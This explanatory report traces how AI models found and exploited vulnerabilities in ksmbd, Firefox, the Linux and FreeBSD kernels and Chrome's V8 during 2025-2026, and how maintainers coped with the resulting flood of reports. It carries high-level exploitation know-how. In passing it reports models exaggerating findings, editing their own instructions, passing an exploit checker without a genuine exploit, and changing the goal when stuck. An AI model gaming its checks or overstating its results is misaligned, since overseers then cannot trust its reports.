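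Human experts were avoiding bugs like this one too. In October 2025, Doyensec published *ksmbd* (2025), which describes how its team exploited a different ksmbd bug. The team was choosing among bugs it had found itself and began with the use-after-frees, which have a reputation for almost always being exploitable. Many of them needed precise timing, so the team put them off and picked a buffer overflow. That bug was enough to take full control of the machine from an ordinary account. An attack across the network would also have needed an information leak, which the team had not found.

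In September 2025, a team called Crusaders of Rust announced a remote ksmbd exploit that needed no action by the victim, according to the newsletter Computer Newsletter Attack (2025). It combined two bugs from 2023, neither of them Heelan's. Heelan describes asking o3 only to find bugs, and people who could write exploits had easier bugs to work on, so we can infer little about what o3 could do from the lack of a public exploit for the logoff bug.

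Models kept finding bugs in ksmbd, but no one reported an exploit for them. *Getting llms drunk to find remote linux kernel oob writes*, titled after its author's half-joking name for the method, describes two more remote memory bugs found there in 2026. This time a team of agents searched for bugs and a separate program checked their claims. The author kept that program out of the agents' reach because every leading model would eventually exaggerate its findings, and some edited their own instructions. The author thought one of the bugs would probably yield a "toy" remote exploit, given enough spending on models and a lab with modern defences turned off.

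### What Heelan expected in 2025

Heelan told expert vulnerability researchers and exploit developers that "the machines aren't about to replace you". He expected models to make them much more productive. He thought o3 had a reasonable chance of solving, or helping to solve, a problem that fits in fewer than 10,000 lines of code. o3 would still produce nonsense at times, but for the first time the chance of a correct answer was high enough to be worth an expert's effort. He wrote that people in the field should work out where to use models even if the models never improved again.

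His experiment supports this for finding bugs. As a specialist, he got one new vulnerability and a correction to his own work from o3, even though the model was wrong or reported nothing most of the time. The claim is more of a guess for exploit developers, since he had not tested o3 on exploit development.

One reader objected to Heelan's wording in the post, which said that o3 could "reason" about code and "comprehend" how connections share data. The reader argued that language models only predict which characters come next, and worried that security teams would rely on them for analysis they cannot do. The reader was also not surprised by the new bug, because it was closely related to the one Heelan was testing with, and thought that Heelan, not o3, had discovered it while going through the model's output.

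Heelan replied that he had no interest in the philosophical question and cared about "Can I build useful things with this tool". He said readers could replace "comprehend" with "solve", and that he would say the same of a fuzzer that managed a similar problem. He found it more helpful to think of a model as something like a fuzzer, which produces many samples for something else to check. If the samples could be checked reliably, he said, it would not matter if 99% of them were nonsense.

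Heelan's answer addresses the wording but not the similarity between the two bugs. Both involve the release of the same user record, and he had told o3 to look for this type of flaw. A search for unfamiliar kinds of bugs might well have gone worse. Unlike the Kerberos bug, though, the logoff bug depends on a second connection and on timing, and o3 had to work both out from the code. Heelan and o3 share the credit, since the report would have been useless if he had not read it and recognised what it was.

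Heelan revised part of his 2025 view in January 2026, after agents he had built wrote working exploits for another program. He said in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the results had changed his expectations of what AI would automate and when.

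## Early 2026: models find bugs faster than people can check them

In Heelan's experiment, o3 found one new vulnerability, and he had to pick it out of the reports from 100 runs. Nine months later, in February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and announced that it had already used the model to find more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues, who ran the search, wrote that people had validated all of them. Developers had fuzzed some of the affected projects for years, and some of the bugs were decades old.

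### A simple search and an automatic test

The team gave Claude a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest source code, ordinary utilities, debuggers and fuzzers, but no instructions for using these tools and no specialist advice on finding bugs. The team concentrated on memory bugs because a memory-error detector can confirm them. Many crashes have no serious effect on security, so Claude also criticised its own findings, removed duplicates and ranked the rest.

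Carlini and colleagues' April report on Mythos Preview describes the simple harness they had also used in earlier searches. Each copy of the agent focuses on a different file, so many copies can work at once without all finding the same bug. The agent reads the code, runs the program to test suspected bugs, and finishes with either a proof of concept or a statement that it found nothing. Another copy of the model then judges whether each reported bug is "real and interesting", to filter out bugs that are technically valid but would affect hardly anyone.

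With so few instructions, Claude had to choose its own methods. It tried fuzzing Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, and then reading its code, but neither worked. It then read the history of changes to the code, found a security fix and turned to variant analysis, which Google's researchers had set up by hand for Big Sleep. That analysis led it to a crash.

CGIF is a library for GIF images whose developers had assumed that compressing data always makes it smaller. Claude used details of the compression method to work out a rare exception and write a proof of concept. A fuzzer could run every line of CGIF without finding this bug, because triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations.

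Most of the human work came after the search. Anthropic's security researchers validated each of the first findings and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the company brought in outside researchers to help.

### Two weeks on Firefox

Anthropic's work on the Firefox browser began as a test for its models. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, explain that an earlier model had nearly solved an existing test that involved reproducing known vulnerabilities, so they built a harder one from old Firefox vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 reproduced many of these too, but it might have read about some of them in training. The team therefore asked it to find new bugs in the current version of Firefox.

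Claude reported a use-after-free in Firefox's JavaScript engine after twenty minutes. One researcher confirmed it on a separate machine and passed it to two colleagues, who also confirmed it. The researchers then sent a report to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, with a patch that Claude wrote and they checked. By the time they had finished, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

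Mozilla soon encouraged the team to send all its findings in bulk without validating each crash first. Over two weeks, Claude scanned nearly 6,000 files and the team submitted 112 reports. Mozilla counted 22 vulnerabilities among them and rated 14 of those as high severity. That was more Firefox vulnerabilities than were reported from all sources in any month of 2025.

According to Carlini and colleagues, all 112 reports described real bugs. But Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* describes 90 of them as bugs outside the security-sensitive group, so only about one report in five concerned a vulnerability. The automatic test was very good at showing that something was broken, but Mozilla's engineers still had to decide whether each bug mattered for security.

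Each report came with a minimal test case, so engineers could quickly reproduce the problem, and they began making fixes within hours. Mozilla's team also valued the detailed proofs of concept and suggested patches. None of this required a working exploit, and Opus 4.6 was far worse at writing exploits than at finding bugs.

hanno (2026), who has experience with security vulnerabilities, initially thought that anyone with Anthropic's money and a team of top security people could have found plenty of bugs in Firefox. This is a fair objection to crediting the model alone for the number of bugs, but hanno found it harder to maintain as similar reports arrived at many other projects. The number also kept rising at Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026).

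### Carlini's bugs in the Linux kernel

Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, used Opus 4.6 to search the Linux kernel with even less preparation than Heelan. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes his method, based on a conference talk he gave. A short script went through the kernel's source files one at a time. For each file, it started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt to find a vulnerability and a hint to look in that file. Heelan had selected the relevant functions for o3 and explained how ksmbd worked and who might attack it.

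The bug Carlini chose to present was in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. The server keeps a copy of certain replies in case it has to send them again. One kind of reply can be much longer than the space set aside for the copy, so the server writes past the end of that space. To find this bug, Claude had to understand how the server handles two clients that want to lock the same file.

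Lynch dates the flaw to March 2003, but the change record he quotes is from September of that year, so the flaw is slightly younger than the 23 years in the title. The developer who chose the size wrote that it was enough for the largest reply the server then needed to keep, and that support for locking would follow soon. The space was probably adequate at first and became too small when developers added locking. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that developers have since patched the bug.

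Carlini said of such overflows that an attacker can reach over a network, "I have never found one of these in my life before." He called the ones Claude had found remotely exploitable, but Lynch does not describe an exploit for any of them. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, later failed to exploit the remotely reachable memory bugs it found in the kernel, so "remotely exploitable" is best read as Carlini's judgement about the flaws, not as a report of a working exploit.

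Lynch searched the kernel's records and found five vulnerabilities that Carlini had either fixed or reported. Two of them were in ksmbd, the component Heelan had studied. Carlini also had several hundred crashes that he had not reported to the maintainers, because he had not had time to check them and refused to send "potential slop". When he tried to reproduce the results with two older models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which were eight and six months old, they found only a small fraction of the bugs.

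As in Heelan's experiment, checking the results was harder than running more searches. If Carlini had 300 crashes and each took two hours to check, one person would need 15 working weeks to check them all, not counting time to fix the bugs.

### Can a model decide which bugs matter?

A model that could do triage reliably would remove much of this work. Anthropic's main evidence that Mythos Preview could do so was the contractors' check of 198 reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity grade in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The check covered only Mythos Preview, so it doesn't show how well Opus 4.6 had graded its own findings.

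The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists only four levels: critical, high, medium and low. A model that answered "high" every time would be within one level on every bug that was not low. The 89% is a stronger result, but Carlini and colleagues sent the most severe bugs to their contractors first. The sample therefore probably contained few bugs that the model had graded low, and it cannot show how often the model dismissed a serious bug.

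A larger check had weaker results. By May 2026, outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 reports of bugs that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. According to Anthropic's update on Project Glasswing, 90.6% of the reports described real bugs, but the reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of the reports as high or critical.

Maintainers judged the findings more harshly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' for the findings where Anthropic's public record gives both. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. The comparison covers a small part of what the models found, because maintainers don't rate every bug and Anthropic withholds details until the disclosure period ends. Garrity also reports that of the five findings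 Mythos Preview submitted for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

The gap probably comes in part from what maintainers know about their own software, such as which functions an outsider can reach and which users the program already trusts. In the discussion under hanno's posts, a systemd developer said that the quality of AI reports had "skyrocketed" in late 2025, but that models often misunderstood the project's security rules and reported real bugs that were not security issues. hanno replied that people have the same difficulty, and that deciding what counts as a security issue is partly a value judgement.

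People therefore still checked most reports before disclosure. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises that a human researcher will generally have confirmed each finding, and that the company will usually accept the maintainers' view of its severity. Carlini and colleagues warned that they might eventually have to relax their review. Some maintainers were already asking for unchecked findings, as Mozilla had. They get these reports sooner, but have to weed out the false ones themselves.

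### Bugs that do not crash

Nearly all the best figures from this period concern memory bugs. A memory-error detector applies the same rule to every program, but a logic bug breaks a rule specific to one program, such as who may read a document or reset a password, so someone has to know that rule to confirm the bug.

Researchers can write a test for a particular rule, such as one that checks whether an account can be opened without the password. But they need a new test for each rule, and the test will be wrong if they have misunderstood what the developers intended. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could often identify what code was meant to do, and reported that it had found several ways to bypass logins completely. They acknowledged that they could not validate such findings as reliably as memory bugs, which they could validate almost perfectly.

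This can be hard because people may agree on what the code does but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. In one of their own examples, the Linux kernel deliberately reveals one of its memory addresses. They count this as a vulnerability because an attacker could use the address to defeat the random placement of the kernel. But a threat model that a long-standing kernel maintainer drafted for the project in May 2026 classes leaked kernel addresses as bugs that developers should fix, not as security bugs (Tarreau, 2026, *Documentation*).

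### From bad reports to too many good ones

In 2025, kernel maintainers' main complaint about AI bug reports was that the reports were wrong. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a member of the kernel's security team, said in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025) that the team was receiving about one invented report a week.

By spring 2026, the complaint had shifted from poor reports to the volume of correct ones. Willison (2026) reproduces figures from Willy Tarreau, who wrote the draft threat model. About two years earlier, the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week. This rose to perhaps ten a week over the following year, an increase Tarreau blamed entirely on poor AI reports. From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten a day, most of them correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

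The figures are one maintainer's estimates, but maintainers elsewhere noticed a similar change. Kroah-Hartman and a curl developer both told hanno they were seeing accurate reports. Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams".

Tarreau said most reports were correct, but he wrote in draft guidance that most bugs sent to the kernel's security team were ordinary bugs that should have gone through normal channels. As at Mozilla, a report could describe a real bug but wrongly label it a vulnerability. There were still false reports too. In *LLMs and the kernel security process*, a set of slides from 2026, Kroah-Hartman put the error rate of the best models at one in four.

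Duplicate reports added to maintainers' workload. Tarreau said that cases of two people finding the same bug with similar tools now occurred every day, which had never happened before. He therefore advises reporters to treat any bug found with AI as already public, but not to publish the input that triggers it. If several researchers can find a bug on the same day, an attacker may find it too, so keeping it secret for months offers less protection. From January 2027, Anthropic will also shorten its usual wait before sharing a bug's details from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for others. Overloaded maintainers will have to work faster, although they can ask for extensions.

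Kernel developers tried to pass some of the work back to the people sending reports. According to Tom's Hardware, Linux creator Linus Torvalds asked them to also read the documentation and write a patch. Kroah-Hartman's slides list the new threat model, a request for a first attempt at a patch, and funding for a full-time developer to help the security team. But finished patches also add work, and by September, TechSpot (2026) reported that each kernel release was fixing nearly 2,000 listed vulnerabilities, compared with about 500 in earlier releases.

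### A queue at every later step

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of findings from its own searches at each stage of review and reporting. By 2 November 2026, its models had produced 37,966 candidates, including crashes and untested hypotheses. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% as real, counting duplicates and bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix. Fewer than a third of the roughly 6,000 confirmed bugs had reached maintainers through this review process.

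Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings directly, without the outside firms' check. In total, maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629 of the bugs. The number patched will rise, since patches take time. But Anthropic says human triage and review limit how much it can disclose, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

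These queues also help explain why so many bugs from early 2026 have no published exploit. Opus 4.6 was poor at writing exploits, so skilled people still had to write them. The same people were best able to check crashes, judge severity and write patches, and hundreds of findings were waiting for them.

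## March and April 2026: the same exploit tasks given to two models

Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could write exploits for the Firefox bugs the model had just found, and it did poorly. In April 2026, the company gave the same bugs and the same goal to Mythos Preview, which did far better.

### Opus 4.6 tries to exploit its own finds

For the March test, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities they had sent to Mozilla and asked it to turn them into attacks. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how they judged success. The exploit had to read a secret file on the test system and write a copy of it elsewhere. Browsers don't let a web page's code do either, so a pass meant the exploit had broken the JavaScript engine's rules. A separate system ran each exploit on a fresh copy of the target. The team had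 to tighten this check several times because Claude kept finding ways to pass it without a genuine exploit.

The target was a version of Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and some of its other protections. An exploit that worked there would not have taken over a real user's computer, because Firefox's sandbox would have contained it.

The team made about 350 attempts, with hints that pointed the model to different pieces of code, and spent about $4,000. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Ben Asher and colleagues concluded from this that Claude was much better at finding these bugs than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one.

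The cost comparison is hard to check because the team did not publish the cost of the search. Two exploits for $4,000 is $2,000 each, so a tenfold difference implies about $200 for each vulnerability found. The $2,000 figure is also very rough, because with only two successes in 350 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2%.

The exploit that the team analysed used a type confusion, a bug in which a program treats one kind of data as another. The crashing input supplied to Claude already provided most of what it needed to gain the first primitives, and the attack required neither a second bug nor a careful arrangement of memory. The team thought this might be why Claude succeeded with this bug and failed with others, but wasn't sure. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, failed the test completely. Even so, Ben Asher and colleagues wrote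 in March that the gap between finding and exploiting vulnerabilities was unlikely to last very long.

### Mythos Preview on the same bugs

A month later, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in a rerun of the test. In 29 more attempts it achieved register control, meaning it could choose some of the values in the processor's registers when the program crashed. Register control is often a late step towards an exploit, but it doesn't yet let an attacker run code.

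Carlini and colleagues did not say how many attempts this took, but the number is in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic had turned the March experiment into a standard test with five attempts at each of 50 groups of related crashes, or 250 in all. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in 72.4% of its attempts. *Firefox 147*, a web page that reproduces the results in the system card's charts, lists the same percentage, along with Opus 4.6's scores on the standard test.

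| Test | Model | Working exploit | Partial control only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, about 350 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 2 attempts (about 0.6%) | not reported |
| April, 250 attempts | Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 14.4% |
| April, 250 attempts | Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 11.6% |
| April, two most exploitable bugs removed | Opus 4.6 | about 0% | 7.6% |
| April, two most exploitable bugs removed | Mythos Preview | 4.4% | 80.8% |

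The March and April tests are close enough to compare. Both required the model to copy a secret file, left out the sandbox, and supplied crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. The main difference is that the hints varied in March, while each April prompt named one group of crashes as a starting point. Opus 4.6 did about equally badly in both, so the new format does not explain the jump.

Almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still gained partial control most of the time but rarely finished an exploit. Altogether it used four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6. We can therefore infer little from the 72.4% about its chances with a typical Firefox bug. But an attacker needs only one bug that works, and Mythos Preview was very good at picking one out.

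Picking the right bug and exploiting it turned out to be separate skills. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better after Anthropic removed the two best bugs. Based on a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet had also identified these bugs as the most promising and focused on them, but could not turn them into exploit primitives.

Anthropic has not published the cost of the April attempts. If each attempt had cost ten times the March average of about $11, a working exploit would still have cost about $160, but most of the money would have been spent on exploiting the same two bugs again.

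Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits, and attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. Not all later models improved as much. In June, Anthropic reported that a newer restricted model, Mythos 5, succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8, which the company had released for general use, succeeded in only 8.8%. It often reached register control but seldom got further.

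The next general-purpose model, Opus 5, had a similar weakness. According to Anthropic's system card, it was better than Opus 4.8 at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The blogger thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that it came close to Mythos 5 in partial successes on the Firefox test, but its full success rate was only about halfway between Opus 4.8's and Mythos 5's. Some models were still much better at finding bugs than at exploiting them, months after Mythos Preview had shown that a model could do both.

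### One FreeBSD bug, two exploits

Two accounts of one FreeBSD bug, CVE-2026-4747, let readers compare how much help the models needed. The bug is a buffer overflow in code that checks requests to the kernel's file-sharing server. FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory on 26 March and credited "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". Only servers that have loaded one optional kernel module are vulnerable.

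Three days later, the security firm Calif gave Claude the advisory and asked it to set up a vulnerable machine and attack it. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) puts the total time at about eight hours. Claude worked for about four of them, and the person in charge was away from the keyboard for much of the day. Claude produced two exploits, each of which gave a remote attacker full control of the server.

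Calif, which says Claude wrote everything itself, published the 44 prompts its researcher typed. Many concern the test machine or the write-up, but some steered the attack. The researcher told Claude that FreeBSD does not randomise where its kernel sits in memory, pointed it to an exploit for another FreeBSD bug as an example, and rejected plans that relied on access a remote attacker would not have. The researcher also told it to solve the problem in stages, check each stage with a debugger and keep notes.

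Carlini and colleagues published their account in April. They had given Mythos Preview the FreeBSD source code in their usual harness and had also asked it to write exploits so that they could identify the most severe bugs. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced a working exploit.

| | Calif | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude, apparently Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
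| Starting point | Public advisory describing the bug | Kernel source code |
| Human help | Direction during the work | None after the first request |
| Time | About eight hours, four of them model work | Several hours, including the search |
| Result | Full control from another machine | Full control from another machine |

Calif does not name the model it used, but Carlini and colleagues say that an independent research company, almost certainly Calif, had exploited the bug with Opus 4.6 and that success had "required human guidance". Calif's prompts show that Claude received guidance, and some of the corrections look important, but neither company reports letting Opus 4.6 try alone from the advisory. Anthropic also does not say how many runs Mythos Preview needed. Mythos Preview clearly did more, since it also had to find the bug, but the two accounts do not establish exactly how much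 help Opus 4.6 needed.

Anthropic finished its exploit before Calif, which believed its own was the first for a remote kernel bug that an AI had both found and exploited. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's public record of the bug, shows that Carlini sent the FreeBSD developers working exploits on 19 March, ten days before Calif began. Carlini told the developers that he had used a language model to find the bug but had validated it himself, reproduced the attack on a fresh machine and written the email. So the autonomous part of Anthropic's work covered finding the bug and writing the exploit, but not the final check or the disclosure.

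The bug was also unusually easy to exploit. Compilers can add a check value that reveals when data has overflowed its buffer, but FreeBSD's build settings left it out of this function. The kernel was at a fixed address, so the exploit didn't need an information leak. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that every defence that would normally stop such an attack happened to be missing, and call the exploit relatively straightforward.

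Calif concluded that humans were no longer the only ones who could develop exploits. A reader commented on the post that, with these defences absent, Claude had only matched what people were doing in the 1990s. The technique does date from then, but Claude also had to build the test system, find and correct its own errors, and keep the server running while it delivered the attack in pieces. People had previously done that work too. Another reader said the Claude models they tried had refused to write an exploit for the same bug.

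Some of Anthropic's staff had less security knowledge than Calif's researcher. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find bugs that would let an attacker run code remotely, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. The account doesn't name the targets or give the number of attempts or the failure rate, so readers can't tell how typical this was. The engineers also worked at the company that built the model and could presumably ask expert colleagues for help. Still, if the account is accurate, a person could obtain an exploit without being able to write one or give the model useful technical advice.

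### Results on other software

In the Firefox test, the models received bugs that Opus 4.6 had already found. In another internal Anthropic test, the models must find their own. The test uses about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, with roughly 7,000 entry points, or places where a tester can feed data into a program. Each model gets one run at each entry point, and Anthropic grades the worst crash it produces on a five-level scale, from a basic crash to one that lets an attacker control which instructions the program runs next.

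Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the first level in 150 to 175 cases, the second about 100 times, and the third only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the lowest two levels and a handful on the third and fourth, and it reached the fifth on ten separate, fully patched targets. It found more than twice as many low-level crashes as either older model, but the more important difference was at the fifth level, which neither of them reached. Even so, Mythos Preview reached that level from only ten of 7,000 entry points, though many of those entry points may not lead to an exploitable bug.

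Cheng and colleagues later compared the models on two tests that outside researchers had designed. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, Mythos Preview managed to run code of its choice with 21 of the bugs. No other model did so with any of them using the same harness. One of Mythos Preview's exploits was nearly certain to work each time, whereas the public exploits for that bug depended on luck. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the test, said he had discussed the same plan with the writer of an earlier exploit, but they had quickly dismissed it as too complex.

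The other test, ExploitGym, comes from the University of California, Berkeley, and partner institutions. It covers 898 patched bugs in V8, the Linux kernel and OSS-Fuzz projects. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview exploited the intended bug in 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 in 15. This tenfold difference is probably a better guide to the improvement than the Firefox result, which relied heavily on two bugs. Mythos Preview still failed on more than 80% of the tasks, even though the researchers switched off the optional mitigations for this comparison.

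In Anthropic's own test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory bugs (n-days) in the Linux kernel, reported in 2024 and 2025, and asked it which might be exploitable. It chose 40. They then asked it to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user administrator privileges, combining bugs where necessary. More than half of these attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first prompt.

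That makes at least 21 exploits from the original 100 bugs. The success rate among the 40 depends partly on how well Mythos Preview chose them, and nobody checked whether the 60 it did not choose were exploitable. Carlini and colleagues do not report a score for Opus 4.6 on this task.

They describe two of the exploits in detail. The first took half a day and less than $1,000 to create. The second combined two bugs and took less than a day and under $2,000. A kernel defence blocked the most useful reads for the second exploit, and the model found which parts of memory the defence did not cover. In Bajaj and colleagues' work, Opus 4.6 had needed an expert to get past a kernel check, although that was for a different bug. A skilled researcher has typically needed days to weeks to turn a published bug into an exploit.

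The team chose these two examples because they showed the model at its best. Both exploits need a permission that most hardened machines do not give ordinary users, and rebuilding the kernel with other settings would probably break them. Mythos Preview may also have used material memorized in training, since in a few cases it cited published guides to exploiting the bug it was working on. Carlini and colleagues doubt that memorization explains the results, because the model had written similarly sophisticated exploits for new bugs. They could not yet publish those exploits.

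The researchers spent several days checking and explaining the two exploits. They were sure the attacks worked, because running them gave full control of the machine, but they were less confident that they had understood every detail. In Heelan's experiment, by contrast, a person who knew the code well had to judge whether the model's explanation was right.

### What Mythos Preview could not exploit in April

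Mythos Preview had not produced a remote exploit after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layers of defence.

The model's success on FreeBSD, where the usual defences were absent, supports their explanation. Carlini and colleagues expect models to weaken defences that work mainly by making an attack tedious, because a model can complete tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that create a hard barrier, such as randomising the kernel's position, to remain important. The Linux results fit this prediction, although a remote attacker's limited view of the machine probably mattered too.

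Mythos Preview also failed to produce a working exploit for a bug in a virtual machine monitor, the program that lets several simulated computers share one physical machine. Cloud companies rely on such programs to keep customers apart. The bug let a hostile customer's simulated computer write to the monitor's memory, which an attacker could easily have used to crash the physical machine. Taking control would have been much more serious, because the attacker might then have reached other customers. Carlini and colleagues thought the bug could conceivably form part of an exploit chain.

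None of the three new bugs that the team chose to illustrate the model's searches led to an exploit that ran an attacker's code. They were the virtual machine bug, the OpenBSD bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg that the team thought would be hard to exploit. A bug that people and fuzzers had missed for many years was not necessarily useful to an attacker. The bugs themselves may have been the obstacle, since some flaws don't give an attacker enough control to run code.

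For several browsers, the model built a first exploit alone, and Carlini and colleagues then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. One exploit was extended to let a malicious website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. They combined another with a sandbox escape and an attack on the operating system, which would have let the attacker write to the kernel when a victim visited a web page.

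It is unclear how much of this final work the staff did. Elsewhere in the same post, Carlini and colleagues say the model autonomously wrote a browser exploit that escaped the sandbox. They may be describing a different attack, or counting only the parts the model completed alone. They could not publish the details because the browser makers had not yet fixed the bugs.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some of its unpublished reports and exploits so that it could later prove it had the files at the time. But the fingerprints do not show what the files contain, and Carlini and colleagues note that the files could be empty.

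The system card includes results from outside testers, who had an early version of the model. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they thought would take an expert more than ten hours. The simulation had no active defenders and little security monitoring. The model did not complete a simulation of an industrial control system, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

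The limit on how much text the model could process in a run may have caused some of those failures, because its results were still improving when it reached that limit. By June, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had seen Mythos Preview complete an industrial simulation, probably the same one, in 3 of 10 attempts.

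## April to September 2026: researchers direct while models write exploits

Anthropic's tests in March and April measured what its models could do with little or no help. Security firms mainly wanted a working exploit, and their researchers stepped in whenever a model needed help. Hacktron, Theori, Calif, STAR Labs and Quarkslab described projects of this kind between April and September 2026, and each divided the work between people and models differently.

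### Getting a stuck model moving again

In April 2026, Mohan Pedhapati, chief technology officer of Hacktron, spent about 20 hours helping Claude Opus 4.6 write an exploit for Chrome's V8 engine. He targeted the copy of Chrome inside the chat application Discord. Many desktop applications contain their own copy of the browser, which their makers often update weeks or months after Google updates Chrome. Discord's copy was nine major versions behind, so it still had flaws that Google had already publicly fixed.

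Paganini (2026), in *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, quotes Pedhapati's reason for choosing Discord: its main window has no sandbox, so two bugs are enough for a full chain. A real attack would also have needed a flaw in Discord's website to deliver it, and Pedhapati did not attempt that part.

Pedhapati also ended up choosing the bugs. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* links the test to a V8 flaw that Google had fixed in Chrome 147 on 7 April. Claude therefore only had to turn known bugs into a working exploit, which the same model had nearly always failed to do in Anthropic's Firefox test.

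The work took a week, 1,765 requests and 2.3 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The bill was $2,283, nearly all for Opus 4.6. The news site The Slop counts 22 sessions. In his summary on Hacktron's *Security research & insights* page, Pedhapati describes his 20 hours as "unsticking it from dead ends". The finished exploit opened the computer's calculator, a traditional and harmless way to prove that an attacker could run code.

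Claude lost track of earlier work, guessed at values it could have checked, and sometimes changed the goal when it could not solve a problem. It did not recover from these mistakes by itself. Pedhapati set up the test environment, managed the sessions, and repeatedly gave the model debugger output so that it would work from what the program was actually doing.

Little of Pedhapati's work involved telling Claude how to exploit the bug, according to press accounts. In Bajaj and colleagues' work on the Linux kernel, by contrast, the expert supplied the idea that got the same model past a kernel check. A better harness might have done some of Pedhapati's work, for example by making the model confirm each value in a debugger before using it. But somebody still had to notice when a plausible approach was not working, and VPN Central concludes that the model needed an expert for this at nearly every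 stage.

The model's bill was close to the roughly $2,000 that Anthropic spent for each of Opus 4.6's two successful Firefox exploits. Anthropic's spending covered about 175 attempts per success, whereas Pedhapati steered the model through a single project. The targets were too different to show which method is cheaper. Paganini puts the full cost of the Discord exploit at about $6,283. The $4,000 beyond the model's bill would fit a rate of $200 an hour for Pedhapati's time, which would then have cost nearly twice as much as the model.

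Pedhapati expected later models to need less human help, and ended the title of his post with the question "The Next Model (Mythos?) Won't Need My Help?" Opus 4.7, the next public Claude model, was not a fair test of this. Anthropic released it on 17 April and, according to VPN Central, had deliberately made it weaker at some security tasks than the restricted Mythos Preview and added filters to block dangerous requests. A researcher who got less help from Opus 4.7 could not easily have told whether the model lacked the skill or Anthropic had restricted it.

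### Telling a tool where to look

Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, made the most important human contribution there before the model started work. While working on kernelCTF, a Google contest that pays for kernel exploits, he had studied how ordinary programs can use the Linux kernel's encryption code. He realised that a program could give this code the kernel's in-memory copies of files, including files the program could read but not change. He suspected that few people had looked for bugs there.

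Theori was already using its AI tool, Xint Code, to search other kernel code, and decided to try it on this part of Linux. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) reproduces the three-sentence prompt that a person gave the tool. The person named the code to search, asked the tool to examine everything an ordinary program can reach, and passed on Taeyang Lee's observation about files. The scan took about an hour. Its most severe finding was the bug that Theori named Copy Fail, CVE-2026-31431, and it also found another bug that would let an ordinary user gain full control.

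Copy Fail is a logic bug that lets an ordinary user change the kernel's in-memory copy of a file that the user may only read. It involves three pieces of code, which developers added in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each change seemed reasonable on its own. Finding the bug meant connecting all three, which nobody had done in nearly nine years.

Theori's accounts differ in how much credit they give Xint Code. The company's press release, Theori (2026), says the tool identified the bug in one hour, though it also mentions the research team's expertise. Im writes that the finding began with Taeyang Lee's insight. The bug's website, Copy Fail, calls the discovery "AI-assisted" and credits Lee with the starting idea. That hour covers only the scan, not the earlier research Theori used to decide where to point the tool.

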